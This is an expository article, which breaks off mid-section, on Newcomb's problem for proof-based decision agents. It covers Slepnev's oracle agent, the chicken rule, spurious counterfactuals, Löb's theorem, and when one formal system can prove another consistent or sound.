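# Can a decision agent prove that its predictor's formal system is sound, and what should it do if it cannot?

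## Newcomb's problem for programs that reason by proof

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among actions. The physicist William Newcomb devised it and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the choice, a very reliable predictor (Omega, in Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* and much other recent writing) has put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take that box alone, and has otherwise left the box empty. There are four possible payoffs:

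| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Nozick restated the case for each choice in a letter that Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). People who take one box almost certainly find the million in it, and people who take both almost certainly find $1,000, so taking one box has the higher expected gain. This holds for any predictor that is more than 50.05 per cent accurate. The case for taking both is that the money is already in the box or it is not, and either way taking both pays $1,000 more. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to the magazine, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both.

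Nozick sided with the two-boxers, and compared the problem to that of someone who may have inherited a fatal gene that also produces a taste for scholarship. Giving up an academic career would be good news about the gene, but would not remove it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, answer this type of argument by pointing out that a predictor contains a model of the agent's decision procedure, while a gene or lesion does not. They compare the agent and the predictor's model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which may differ in design but must agree on any sum if both work.

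Around 2010, writers on the forum LessWrong began to take the comparison literally and replace both the agent and the predictor with computer programs. The predictor's reliability can then be specified exactly, instead of being described as "very reliable", and one can prove what the agent will do. The resulting agent chooses by searching for formal proofs about its own payoffs. The hard case is when the predictor also works by proof, from its own axioms, because the agent's choice can then depend on what the agent's axioms prove about the predictor's axioms.

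### Theories, proofs and truth

A formal system, or theory, consists of axioms and rules of inference that a computer can check. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier formulas. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the natural numbers, has axioms for successor (the next number up), addition and multiplication. Two of these, x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′, where the dash marks the successor, yield 1 + 1 = 2 in two steps: 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′ = 0″. PA also has the induction scheme, which states that if a property holds of 0, and holds of the next number whenever it holds of a number, then it holds of all numbers. Even proving 0 + x = x, which swaps the terms in the first axiom's sum, requires induction. ZFC, the standard theory of sets, is far stronger and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's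 Incompleteness Theorems*, more than suffices for all ordinary mathematics. For example, ZFC proves that no list contains every real number, a theorem about infinite sets, which are outside PA's subject matter.

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1 is inconsistent, since PA already proves 0 ≠ 1, and an inconsistent theory proves every sentence. A theory is sound if everything it proves about the numbers is true. Soundness implies consistency, but a theory can be consistent without being sound. An example, used again below, is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, then so is the enlarged theory, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. But the added axiom is then false, so the enlarged theory is unsound.

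Logicians give every formula and every proof a code number, so a sentence of arithmetic can express a claim about proofs. The notation □φ, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains in detail, abbreviates "some number codes a correct proof of φ in PA"; a subscript, as in □_T φ, marks a different theory T. So □(1 + 1 = 2) is true because of the two-step proof above. The sentence □(0 = 1) means that PA is inconsistent, and its negation is called Con(PA). A sentence φ can be true while □φ is false, since Gödel constructed a sentence that is true of the numbers but that PA does not prove.

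### The agent

Vladimir Slepnev, who credits the basic idea jointly to Vladimir Nesov, described the agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). (UDT is updateless decision theory, on which an agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed it to do.) The whole situation is a program U, which takes no input and returns the payoff. The agent is a program A, which U calls. In the simplest version the predictor does not reason about the agent at all. It runs the agent's code and looks at the answer:

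```
U():
    small = 1000
    if A() = 1, then large = 1000000; otherwise large = 0
    if A() = 1, return large
    if A() = 2, return small + large
```

Here A()=1 means taking only the opaque box, and A()=2 means taking both. The call to A on the third line is the prediction, and the later calls are the choice. A has access to its own source code and U's, and has a theory S, such as PA. A proceeds as follows.

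1. For each action a in turn, check whether S proves A()≠a. If it does, take action a at once.
2. For each action a, find a number u such that S proves "if A()=a, then U()=u". If some action has no such number, stop without choosing.
3. Take the action with the highest u.

An ordinary program could not carry out these steps, because a search for a proof that does not exist never ends, and the program cannot detect this. Slepnev therefore equips A with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports in one step whether a given search ever ends. Earlier versions of the agent stopped searching at a fixed proof length, and Slepnev objected that nothing in U determines what that length should be. The oracle removes this arbitrary limit but makes A impossible to build. A uses the oracle only to check whether a search for a proof in S would succeed, and S needs a few axioms about the oracle to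 prove statements about programs that call it.

Step 1 looks perverse because it makes the agent do what S has ruled out. Slepnev calls it "playing chicken with the universe", and it is now known as the "chicken rule". Nesov had formulated it some months earlier. Its purpose becomes clear when we try to prove that the agent gets the million.

### Why it takes one box

Half of the proof is easy. If A()=1, every call to A returns 1, so the box is full and U returns 1,000,000. If A()=2, the box is empty and U returns 1,000. S proves both conditionals from the code of U alone. The payoffs of $0 and $1,001,000 cannot occur, because they would require the same program to return different answers on different calls.

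We must still show that S proves no other payoffs for the two actions, which is difficult for a reason that is not specific to Newcomb's problem. A deterministic program takes exactly one action. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask how to describe the situation in which it takes another, since a deterministic part of the world would then do something it does not do. In PA, as in ordinary mathematics, "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false. If the agent in fact takes both boxes, then "if A()=1, then U()=0" and "if A()=1, then U()=42" are both true. A proved conditional that holds only because the agent does not take the action is a spurious counterfactual, and an agent that acts on one can make a very bad choice. Probabilities do not easily solve this problem, because the probability of a payoff given an action that certainly does not occur is zero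 divided by zero.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give an example in which an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and U is the value of the bill it takes. This agent has no chicken rule. It spends a long time searching for a proof of some sentence of the form "if A()=5 then U()=x, and if A()=10 then U()=y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the sentence with x=5 and y=0. Suppose the search turns up a proof of P. The agent then takes the $5, so both halves of P are true, the first because U()=5 and the second because A()=10 is false. So if P is provable, P is true. This argument can be formalized in the agent's theory, so the theory proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, it then also proves P. Given enough time to find a proof of P, the agent therefore takes the $5, because it has proved that U()=0 if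 it takes the $10.

This reasoning is valid, and more searching does not correct it. Looking at short proofs first works in the example, where the honest proof is very short, but it is not a reliable cure. Slepnev, posting as cousin_it (2012), points out in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* that one can add a long computation to the branch of U that pays more. The honest proof then grows because it has to work through the computation, while the spurious proof skips that branch and stays about as short.

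The chicken rule prevents this problem if S is sound. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem S proved "if A()=1, then U()=42". S also proves "if A()=1, then U()=1,000,000". U cannot return both numbers, so S would prove A()≠1. Step 1 would then make the agent take action 1, so S would have proved something false, which is impossible if S is sound. The same argument covers action 2. Each action therefore has exactly one provable payoff, so the agent compares 1,000,000 with 1,000, takes one box, and gets the million.

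The italicized sentence contains the assumption about the agent's own theory. Slepnev first wrote that a wrong proof would make S inconsistent, then changed the word to "unsound" after a reader objected. In the discussion under the post, Slepnev and the commenters worked out what each check in step 1 requires. Suppose the agent checks action 1 before action 2. If S proves A()≠1, then S also proves that it does so, and hence, from the code of A, that A()=1. This is a contradiction, so the consistency of S is enough for action 1. It is not enough for action 2, because the agent reaches that check only if S fails to prove A()≠1, and S cannot prove that it fails to prove something, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. A proof of A()≠2 therefore shows only that S would become inconsistent if Con(S) were added to it.

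The theory from earlier, PA plus "PA is inconsistent", is of this type. Suppose the agent uses it as S. S proves that S is inconsistent, and hence that S proves every statement, including A()≠1. By the chicken rule, S then proves A()=1, and so A()≠2. But S is in fact consistent and does not prove A()≠1, so the oracle answers no for action 1 and yes for action 2, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. If it had checked the actions in the opposite order, it would have taken one box, but only by accident. The one-boxing result therefore needs more than the consistency of S, but it does not need full soundness. It is enough that S remains consistent when Con(S) is added.

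Slepnev also agreed with a commenter that S cannot prove that the payoffs are unique. Proving this takes a stronger theory, such as ZFC if S is PA. An observer who reasons in ZFC can therefore prove that the agent takes one box, but the agent, reasoning in PA, cannot. If the agent could prove A()=1 in S, it could also prove A()≠2, and the chicken rule would make it take both boxes. Nesov had observed in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) that one of the agent's two conditionals must be vacuous, since only one action occurs, but that the agent cannot prove which. Both actions therefore look possible to the agent, so it can compare them.

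### A predictor with axioms of its own

The assumption that the predictor runs the agent's code is generous. Nesov considered a variant in which the prediction comes from a separate program, written quite differently from A but known to return the same answer. S can no longer derive the payoffs from the code of U alone, but it can still prove the two conditionals using the fact that the two programs agree.

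Now remove that fact. Let the predictor have a theory T, which may or may not be the same as S, and let it fill the opaque box if T proves that the agent takes one box. Only one line of U is different:

```
    if T proves "A()=1", then large = 1000000; otherwise large = 0
```

In the comments on Slepnev's 2012 post, a reader, gRR, had already tried out a world program of this general type, in which the agent reasons in PA and the world searches for proofs about the agent in PA plus Con(PA). gRR argued that such a world could lead the agent to take the worse of two actions, but Slepnev questioned a step of the argument and the discussion ended there.

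The new line makes all four payoffs possible again and gives the two that had dropped out a precise meaning. The agent gets $0 if it takes one box and T fails to prove that it does. It gets $1,001,000 if it takes both boxes and T proves, falsely, that it takes one. To prove "if A()=1, then U()=1,000,000", S must show that T finds a proof whenever the agent takes one box, which depends on how much T can prove. To prove "if A()=2, then U()=1,000", S must rule out the $1,001,000 payoff by showing that T does not prove A()=1 when A()=1 is false.

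In the baseline case, an observer assumed from outside that S was sound, and the agent did not need to prove it. Here the agent itself needs to prove that T is sound, at least on this one sentence. If S cannot prove this, the agent may have no proved payoff for taking both boxes, and the agent as Slepnev wrote it would then stop at step 2 without choosing. What the agent does therefore depends on when one theory can prove that another is consistent, or that what the other proves is true.

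## Which formal systems can prove another's consistency

Let S be the agent's theory and T the predictor's. Both contain PA (ZFC contains it in translation, with sets representing numbers), and a computer can list the axioms of each. Under these assumptions, whether S proves Con(T) depends little on what the axioms are about. Most of the answer follows from three facts about the sentence □φ.

### The derivability conditions

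For all sentences φ and ψ of arithmetic:

- D1: if PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
- D2: PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3: PA proves □φ → □□φ.

David Hilbert and Paul Bernays used a clumsier set of conditions in 1939, and Martin Löb put the conditions in their present form in 1955, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

D1 holds because a proof of φ has some code number n, and checking that n codes a correct proof is a finite computation. PA can reproduce any finite computation, so it proves "n codes a proof of φ", and □φ follows. D2 holds because a proof of φ → ψ, followed by a proof of φ, becomes a proof of ψ when ψ is added as the last line. D3 is the argument for D1 carried out inside PA. This is laborious, and the full version takes about a dozen pages according to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a textbook chapter on Gödel's second theorem.

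The same conditions hold for any theory T of the kind described above, with □_T in place of □. D1 also holds across theories, in that if T proves φ, then S proves □_T φ. This is true however strong T is, because the proof of φ in T is finite and S can verify it.

No matching rule holds for sentences that a theory fails to prove. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so if S proves that T fails to prove even one sentence, S also proves Con(T).

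### Löb's theorem

Because PA is sound, □φ → φ is true for every φ. But by Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ only if it already proves φ. The theorem grew out of Leon Henkin's 1952 question about a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Löb answered the question and credited the general theorem to an anonymous referee, who was later identified as Henkin.

The proof also needs the diagonal lemma, which guarantees that for any formula with a blank for a number, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the formula with that sentence's own code number in the blank. Applying the lemma to "if the sentence with code __ is provable, then φ" gives a sentence ψ for which the first line below holds. PA proves every line.

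| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | from 1 |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | from 2 by D1 |
| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | from 3 by D2 |
| 5 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | from 4 by D2 |
| 6 | □ψ → □□ψ | D3 |
| 7 | □ψ → □φ | from 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □φ → φ | the theorem's assumption |
| 9 | □ψ → φ | from 7 and 8 |
| 10 | ψ | from 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □ψ | from 10 by D1 |
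| 12 | φ | from 9 and 11 |

Lines 1 to 7 hold for any φ and show that a proof of ψ would yield a proof of φ. The proof does not use the assumption until line 8. Line 9 is the conditional equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ, and the remaining lines follow. *The Unprovability of Consistency* compares this with Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" appears to prove that Santa Claus exists. The paradox needs a notion of truth that PA cannot express. Löb's proof uses provability instead of truth, and the assumption at line 8 supplies the step from "provable" back to "true". The same argument, with P as φ, led the agent to choose the $5 bill over the $10 bill.

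### Gödel's second theorem

Let φ be 0 = 1. PA proves 0 ≠ 1, so in PA the conditional □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1), which is Con(PA). If PA proved Con(PA), it would also prove 0 = 1 by Löb's theorem. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The same holds for S and T.

Löb's theorem can also be derived from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) describes Löb's theorem as a reformulation of Gödel's theorem for PA+¬φ. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ. Then PA+¬φ proves ¬□φ. PA also proves that if φ is not provable in PA, then PA+¬φ is consistent. PA+¬φ therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Hence PA proves φ.

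*The Logic of Provability* (Japaridze and de Jongh, 1998) points out that PA can even prove Gödel's theorem about itself: Con(PA) → ¬□Con(PA).

These results depend on expressing provability in the ordinary way. The logician J. Barkley Rosser devised an alternative, on which a proof of φ counts only if no proof of ¬φ has a smaller code number. This version does not satisfy all the derivability conditions, and PA can prove that 0 = 1 is not provable in this sense. PA has a proof of 0 ≠ 1 with some code number m, so a proof of 0 = 1 with a larger code would not count, and PA can check the finitely many smaller numbers one by one. But an inconsistent theory may also have no proof of 0 = 1 with a code below m, so a consistency proof in Rosser's sense gives an agent no reason to rely on the predictor.

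### Reflection principles

Even ordinary consistency is a weak property, since a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. An agent would prefer to know that its predictor's theory T is sound. S cannot state its own soundness in one sentence of its language, because no formula of that language defines truth for all its sentences. A formula that did would satisfy D1 to D3 and the assumption of Löb's theorem for every φ, so S would prove every sentence. The usual substitute is the reflection principle □_T φ → φ, a scheme with one instance for each sentence φ.

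By Löb's theorem, a theory proves an instance □φ → φ of its own reflection principle only if it already proves φ, which makes the conditional trivial. A theory that takes every instance of its own reflection principle as an axiom is inconsistent. Let R be the theory whose axioms are those of PA together with □_R φ → φ for every φ, where □_R means provability from all of R's axioms, including the new ones. (The diagonal lemma makes this self-referring definition possible.) Since R proves □_R φ → φ for every φ, Löb's theorem implies that R proves every φ, including 0 = 1. Writers on proof-based agents call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

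The contradiction does not arise if the new axioms concern only the old theory. Let Rfn(PA) be the scheme □φ → φ, where □ still means provability in PA. If PA is sound, every instance is true, so PA+Rfn(PA) is also sound. It proves the soundness of PA sentence by sentence, but it cannot prove its own soundness this way.

*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) defines properties between consistency and soundness. The two lowest matter most here. Call a sentence universal if it claims that every number passes some mechanical test, and existential if it claims that some number does. Suppose a theory T proves a false universal sentence. Then some number n fails the test, and because the test is mechanical, T also proves that n fails. This contradicts the universal sentence, so T is inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore proves no false universal sentences,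 and anyone who proves Con(T) can also prove, without further assumptions, reflection for T's universal theorems, which says that those theorems are true.

The argument fails for existential sentences. T can prove that some number passes a test when no number does, and still refute each candidate without contradiction, because it doesn't have to prove that any particular number passes. Ruling this out requires a stronger property, 1-consistency, which is equivalent to soundness for existential sentences. The claim that an ordinary program halts and returns 1 is existential because it means that some number codes a finished run with that result.

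### How a stronger theory proves a weaker one sound

ZFC proves both that PA is consistent and that it is sound. Chow (2018), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, describes the standard argument, which looks for a structure that satisfies all the axioms and finds one in the natural numbers. In more detail:

1. The axioms of ZFC yield a set N of natural numbers, with addition and multiplication.
2. ZFC defines truth in N by starting from the simplest sentences. An equation is true if its two sides have the same value, "not φ" is true if φ is not, and "for all x, φ(x)" is true if φ(n) is true for every n in N.
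3. Each axiom of PA is true in N. For the induction scheme, consider the set of numbers with the property in question. It contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, so it is all of N.
4. The rules of inference lead from true sentences only to true ones. By induction on the length of proofs, every theorem of PA is true in N.
5. The sentence 0 = 1 is not true in N, so PA does not prove it.

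Step 4 is the soundness of PA as a single theorem, and step 5 is Con(PA).

PA cannot imitate this argument because of step 2. *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) explains that PA can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity, measured by how often "for all" and "there exists" alternate. It can also prove that its axioms up to that level are true. For each finite set of its axioms, PA can therefore prove that the set is consistent. A contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so PA would prove its own consistency if it proved a single sentence covering every finite set. But it needs a different proof for each set, and it never proves that general sentence.

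Chow adds that axioms much weaker than those of ZFC are enough for the argument, and that any consistency proof has to assume something. The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky suggested in a 2010 lecture that PA might be inconsistent. About a year later, Edward Nelson announced a proof that it was, but withdrew it after Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao found an error. A proof in ZFC would have satisfied neither Voevodsky nor Nelson, because ZFC assumes more than PA does. Truth as ZFC defines it is also relative to a universe of sets. *Satisfaction is not absolute* (2013) shows that two models of set theory can have the same natural numbers but differ on which sentences are true of them.

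S can prove Con(T) without containing T. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved Con(PA) from a weak theory of arithmetic plus one principle of induction along an ordering much longer than that of the natural numbers. PA does not prove this principle, but the weak theory lacks much of what PA has, so Gentzen's system is neither stronger nor weaker than PA. *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* gives a cruder example, which is arithmetic with the extra axiom "ZFC is consistent". This theory proves Con(ZFC) in one line but does not prove most of the theorems of ZFC. An agent using it could prove the consistency of a predictor's formal system that proves far more mathematics than the agent's own.

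### Adding one consistency axiom at a time

Adding Con(PA) to PA as an axiom gives PA+1, the weakest theory that contains PA and proves Con(PA). Adding Con(PA+1) to PA+1 gives PA+2, and so on. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) notes that, by Gödel's second theorem, each theory in such a sequence is strictly stronger than the one before. PA+n proves the consistency of PA+m exactly when m is less than n. Some agents and predictors in the literature on Newcomb's problem use these theories.

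PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, but not that PA is sound. The first failure is easy to find. Take the instance of reflection in which φ is □(0 = 1):

□□(0 = 1) → □(0 = 1)

PA+1 cannot prove that if PA proves its own inconsistency, then PA is inconsistent. Suppose it could. Since PA+1 has ¬□(0 = 1) as an axiom, it would also prove ¬□□(0 = 1), which means that PA does not refute Con(PA). But that is equivalent to the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 cannot prove. The sentence □(0 = 1) is existential, so PA+1 cannot prove that PA is sound even for existential sentences, the lowest level at which soundness does not follow from consistency.

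PA+Rfn(PA) is stronger than all the theories PA+n together. Let C be the conjunction of the axioms that PA+n adds to PA, and suppose that PA+Rfn(PA) proves C. Rfn(PA) includes the instance □¬C → ¬C, which together with C implies ¬□¬C. This means that PA+n is consistent, which is the axiom needed for PA+(n+1). By induction, PA+Rfn(PA) proves Con(PA+n) for every n.

In 1939, Alan Turing proposed continuing such sequences past all the finite steps. After PA+1, PA+2 and so on comes their union, PA+ω, then PA+(ω+1), which adds the consistency of the union. The sequence continues along the ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. Turing proved that for every true universal sentence φ, some version of PA+(ω+1) proves φ. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, explains why this does not get around incompleteness. To write down the consistency of an infinite union,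 one must choose a description of its axioms, and that choice can already encode the fact that φ is true.

A simplified version of the trick works for PA itself. Suppose we describe a list of axioms as the usual axioms of PA, plus 0 = 1 if a counterexample to φ ever turns up. If φ is true, these are just the axioms of PA. But anyone who assumes that the theory under this description is consistent can derive φ immediately, since a counterexample would have put 0 = 1 on the list. One must already know φ to see that the description does not add 0 = 1, and Turing, whose example was Fermat's last theorem, wrote that the result "as usual is of no value".

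In 1962 Solomon Feferman proved a stronger theorem, that sequences adding uniform reflection instead of consistency reach every true sentence of arithmetic. Each step adds axioms of the form "for every number x, if the theory so far proves φ(x), then φ(x)". Turing had conjectured that the simpler scheme □φ → φ would be enough, and Feferman refuted this. Pakhomov and colleagues show that ω^n + 1 steps of uniform reflection are enough for any true sentence with 2n+1 alternating blocks of quantifiers, beginning with "for all". Feferman's proof also relies on artificial descriptions of the axioms, in a more intricate way, so it gives no method for discovering truths either.

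"T is consistent" is always a claim about T under some description. An agent that faces a predictor needs to use the description in the predictor's code, and its proof has to concern the search that this code actually runs.

### Two theories cannot prove each other consistent

In every example so far, only one of the two theories proves the other's consistency. Two consistent theories can never prove each other's consistency. Suppose that S proves Con(T) and T proves Con(S).

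1. S proves Con(T), and T can check this finite proof. So T proves □_S Con(T).
2. If T is inconsistent, some number codes a contradiction in T, and S can check that number. This argument can itself be formalized in T, so T proves ¬Con(T) → □_S ¬Con(T).
3. From steps 1 and 2, T proves that if T is inconsistent, then S proves both Con(T) and ¬Con(T). So T proves ¬Con(T) → ¬Con(S).
4. By assumption T proves Con(S), so T proves Con(T).

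By Gödel's second theorem, T is then inconsistent. The same argument with S and T swapped shows that S is inconsistent too. Łełyk and Walsh state the result for circles of any length. If each theory proves the next one consistent and the last proves the first consistent, the theories cannot all be consistent.

So at most one of the agent and the predictor can prove that the other's theory is consistent, and often neither can. The simplest case is when they use the same theory. Even a theory with extra axioms cannot always prove the smaller theory consistent. For example, ZFC is ZF plus the axiom of choice, but neither proves the other consistent. Gödel showed, by an argument that PA can formalize, that if ZF is consistent then so is ZFC. If ZFC proved Con(ZF), it would therefore also prove Con(ZFC), which is impossible.

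For some pairs of theories, neither theory's consistency implies the other's. Walsh notes that logicians have found such pairs only by constructing theories for the purpose. The "natural" theories that mathematicians actually use fall into a single order of strength, but nobody has proved that they must, because "natural" has no precise definition.

Consistent theories cannot prove one another consistent in a circle, but they can form an infinite sequence in which each proves the next one consistent. Łełyk and Walsh report a theorem of Harvey Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay that a computer can generate such a sequence in which every theory is sound and contains PA. PA cannot prove of any such sequence that every theory in it proves the next one consistent. Albert Visser constructed a sequence in which each theory proves every instance of uniform reflection for the next, but none of the theories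 is 1-consistent, so each proves something false. For 2-consistency, the next stronger property, there is no computable sequence in which every theory is 2-consistent and proves that the next one is.

### A consistent theory that proves a falsehood

The theory PA+¬Con(PA), described above as a bad choice for the agent, shows most clearly that consistency does not guarantee soundness. If PA is consistent, then so is this theory, but its extra axiom is false. The theory proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, and it also proves, for each particular number, that this number does not. No contradiction follows, because a proof is finite and cannot combine infinitely many denials.

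PA+¬Con(PA) proves its own inconsistency, so it refutes the instance of its own reflection principle in which φ is 0 = 1. It also cannot start a sequence like PA+1, PA+2 and so on, because adding the axiom that it is consistent produces a contradiction at the first step. Justifying even one step therefore requires more than consistency. Soundness is enough for every step, because if PA is sound, it is consistent, so Con(PA) is true and PA+1 is sound, and the same argument applies to PA+1.

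Suppose the predictor uses PA+¬Con(PA) and the agent uses PA+1. PA proves that if PA is consistent, then so is PA+¬Con(PA), which is the formalized version of Gödel's second theorem. The agent's theory has Con(PA) as an axiom, so it proves that the predictor's theory is consistent. It also proves that one of the predictor's axioms, ¬Con(PA), is false.

The table below collects these cases, on the assumption that every theory in it is consistent.

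| S | T | Does S prove Con(T)? | Does T prove Con(S)? | Does S prove that T's theorems about numbers are true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | PA | No | No | Only where PA already proves the theorem |
| PA+1 | PA | Yes | No | For universal sentences, but not in general |
| PA+Rfn(PA) | PA | Yes | No | Yes, sentence by sentence |
| ZFC | PA+n, for any n | Yes | No | Yes, as a single theorem |
| ZFC | ZF | No | No | Not in general |
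| PA+Con(ZFC) | ZFC | Yes | No | For universal sentences, but not in general |
| PA+1 | PA+¬Con(PA) | Yes | No, it proves that S is inconsistent | No, it proves that one of them is false |
| PA+¬Con(PA) | PA | No, it proves that T is inconsistent | No | No, it proves that some are false |

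## How much the agent must assume about the predictor

The predictor fills the opaque box if its theory T proves A()=1. To rely on this, the agent needs its own theory S to prove that the prediction is correct:

□_T(A()=1) ↔ A()=1

The right-to-left direction means that T proves A()=1 whenever the agent takes one box. The left-to-right direction means that T never proves A()=1 when the agent takes both, which is reflection for T applied to the existential sentence A()=1. A consistent theory can prove false existential sentences, so S may have to prove more than Con(T), depending on how the agent reaches its decision.

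### Agents that provably halt

Suppose A is an ordinary program with no oracle, and S proves that A returns either 1 or 2. An agent that searches all proofs up to a fixed length, and takes both boxes if it finds nothing useful, meets this condition. If A()=1, T can check A's finite computation step by step, so T proves A()=1. If A()=2, T likewise proves A()=2, and therefore proves A()≠1, because a program returns only one value. In that case, if T is consistent, it does not prove A()=1.

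The agent needs this argument inside S, and Con(T) is the only assumption about T that it uses:

| Line | S proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A()=1 or A()=2 | S proves that A halts |
| 2 | A()=1 → □_T(A()=1) | T can check a finished run |
| 3 | A()=2 → □_T(A()=2) | same reason |
| 4 | A()=2 → □_T(A()≠1) | from 3, since A returns only one value |
| 5 | Con(T) | the assumption |
| 6 | □_T(A()=1) → A()≠2 | from 4 and 5 |
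| 7 | □_T(A()=1) → A()=1 | from 1 and 6 |
| 8 | □_T(A()=1) ↔ A()=1 | from 2 and 7 |

If A is certain to halt, A()=1 is equivalent to the universal sentence "no finished run of A returns 2". Consistency is enough here because a consistent theory proves no false universal sentences.

An agent that uses PA+1 can therefore rely on a predictor that uses PA, although PA+1 does not prove that PA is sound. It can even rely on a predictor that uses PA+¬Con(PA), which PA+1 also proves consistent, because the false axiom cannot change the result of a finite computation. If the predictor searches without limit, the agent must assume at least that the predictor's system T is consistent, since an inconsistent T proves A()=1 whatever the agent does.

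### LaVictoire's lemma

In 2015 Patrick LaVictoire proved a version of this equivalence for the theories PA and ZFC. Suppose that A returns 1 or 2, and that ZFC has a proof of about log N symbols that A returns within N steps. Then ZFC also has a proof of about log N symbols that A()=1 if and only if PA proves A()=1. For the forward direction, LaVictoire argues as above that PA can write out the run. The converse follows because ZFC proves PA sound, so if PA proves A()=1, then A()=1.

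Soundness gives the second direction in one step, without assuming that A halts. But the lemma already assumes that A halts, so consistency is enough, and the lemma remains true with PA+1 in place of ZFC.

The condition on proof length is needed because, in the two games that LaVictoire built on the lemma, the program that uses ZFC reads only proofs of up to N symbols, so it could not use a longer proof of the equivalence. PA's proof of A()=1 can be very long because it records every stage of the run. A program that runs for N steps may fill N squares of memory, so describing all the stages can take about N² symbols. The ZFC proof can leave these stages out. ZFC proves once that PA can verify every finished run, then applies this theorem to A. The number N appears in the proof only as a numeral, which has about log N digits. An agent that reads every proof of up to N symbols runs for a number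 of steps exponential in N, but the proof stays short because an expression such as 2^N is also short.

### Agents that depend on an unlimited search

Suppose the agent A is a program that goes through the proofs of PA one by one and returns 1 if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, A runs forever. But a predictor that uses PA+¬Con(PA) has an axiom that such a proof exists, so it proves A()=1 and fills the box even though A never makes a choice.

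If the agent has a halting oracle, it does choose, and the error affects its payoff. Let φ be a sentence that PA does not prove. PA+¬Con(PA) proves □φ all the same, as it does for every sentence, so in this theory every search for a proof in PA provably succeeds. (Like the agent's theory in Slepnev's model, the predictor's theory here also needs a few axioms about the oracle.) Two agents with opposite rules then fare as follows:

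- The first agent takes one box if PA proves φ and both boxes otherwise. It takes both. The predictor has proved A()=1 and filled the opaque box, so the agent gets $1,001,000.
- The second agent takes both boxes if PA proves φ and one box otherwise. It takes one. The predictor's theory proves A()=2 and, being consistent, does not prove A()=1, so the box is empty and the agent gets $0.

Knowing that T is consistent does not help these agents, because the equivalence they would need to prove is false.

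If T is 1-consistent, it never proves A()=1 falsely. For an ordinary program that may run forever, this follows because A()=1 is an existential sentence. For an agent with an oracle, suppose that T proves A()=1 but the agent's run ends with 2. T can check every step of that run except the oracle's negative answers, each of which means that some search never succeeds. Since T proves A()=1, it must also prove that at least one of these searches succeeds. That existential sentence is false, so T is not 1-consistent. No weaker property covers every agent. If T proves falsely that some number passes a test, it mispredicts the program that searches for such a number and returns 1 on finding it. Pudlák notes in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) that arithmetic can define truth for existential sentences, so an agent can take 1-consistency as a single axiom.

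For agents with an oracle, the other half of the equivalence can also fail, even if T is fully sound. Suppose the agent takes both boxes if PA proves 0 = 1, and one box otherwise. It takes one box, but to predict this, T must prove Con(PA). PA is sound but too weak to prove Con(PA), so if T is PA, the predictor leaves the box empty and the agent gets $0.

Slepnev's agent relies on negative answers of this kind. It compares payoffs only after the oracle has determined that S proves neither A()≠1 nor A()≠2. A predictor that retraces this run must prove that S does not prove some statement, and so proves Con(S). If S also proves that T is 1-consistent, it proves Con(T), but two consistent theories cannot prove each other consistent. In one of LaVictoire's games, the agent needs no oracle because it searches only proofs up to a fixed length. In the other, it searches all proofs in PA and moves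 on when a search finds nothing, so it needs an oracle too.

### Predictors that read only short proofs

Any predictor that can be built has to stop searching for proofs at some length N. A contradiction in T may therefore be harmless if deriving it takes far more than N symbols. Con(T, n) denotes the sentence "no proof of 0 = 1 in T has n symbols or fewer".

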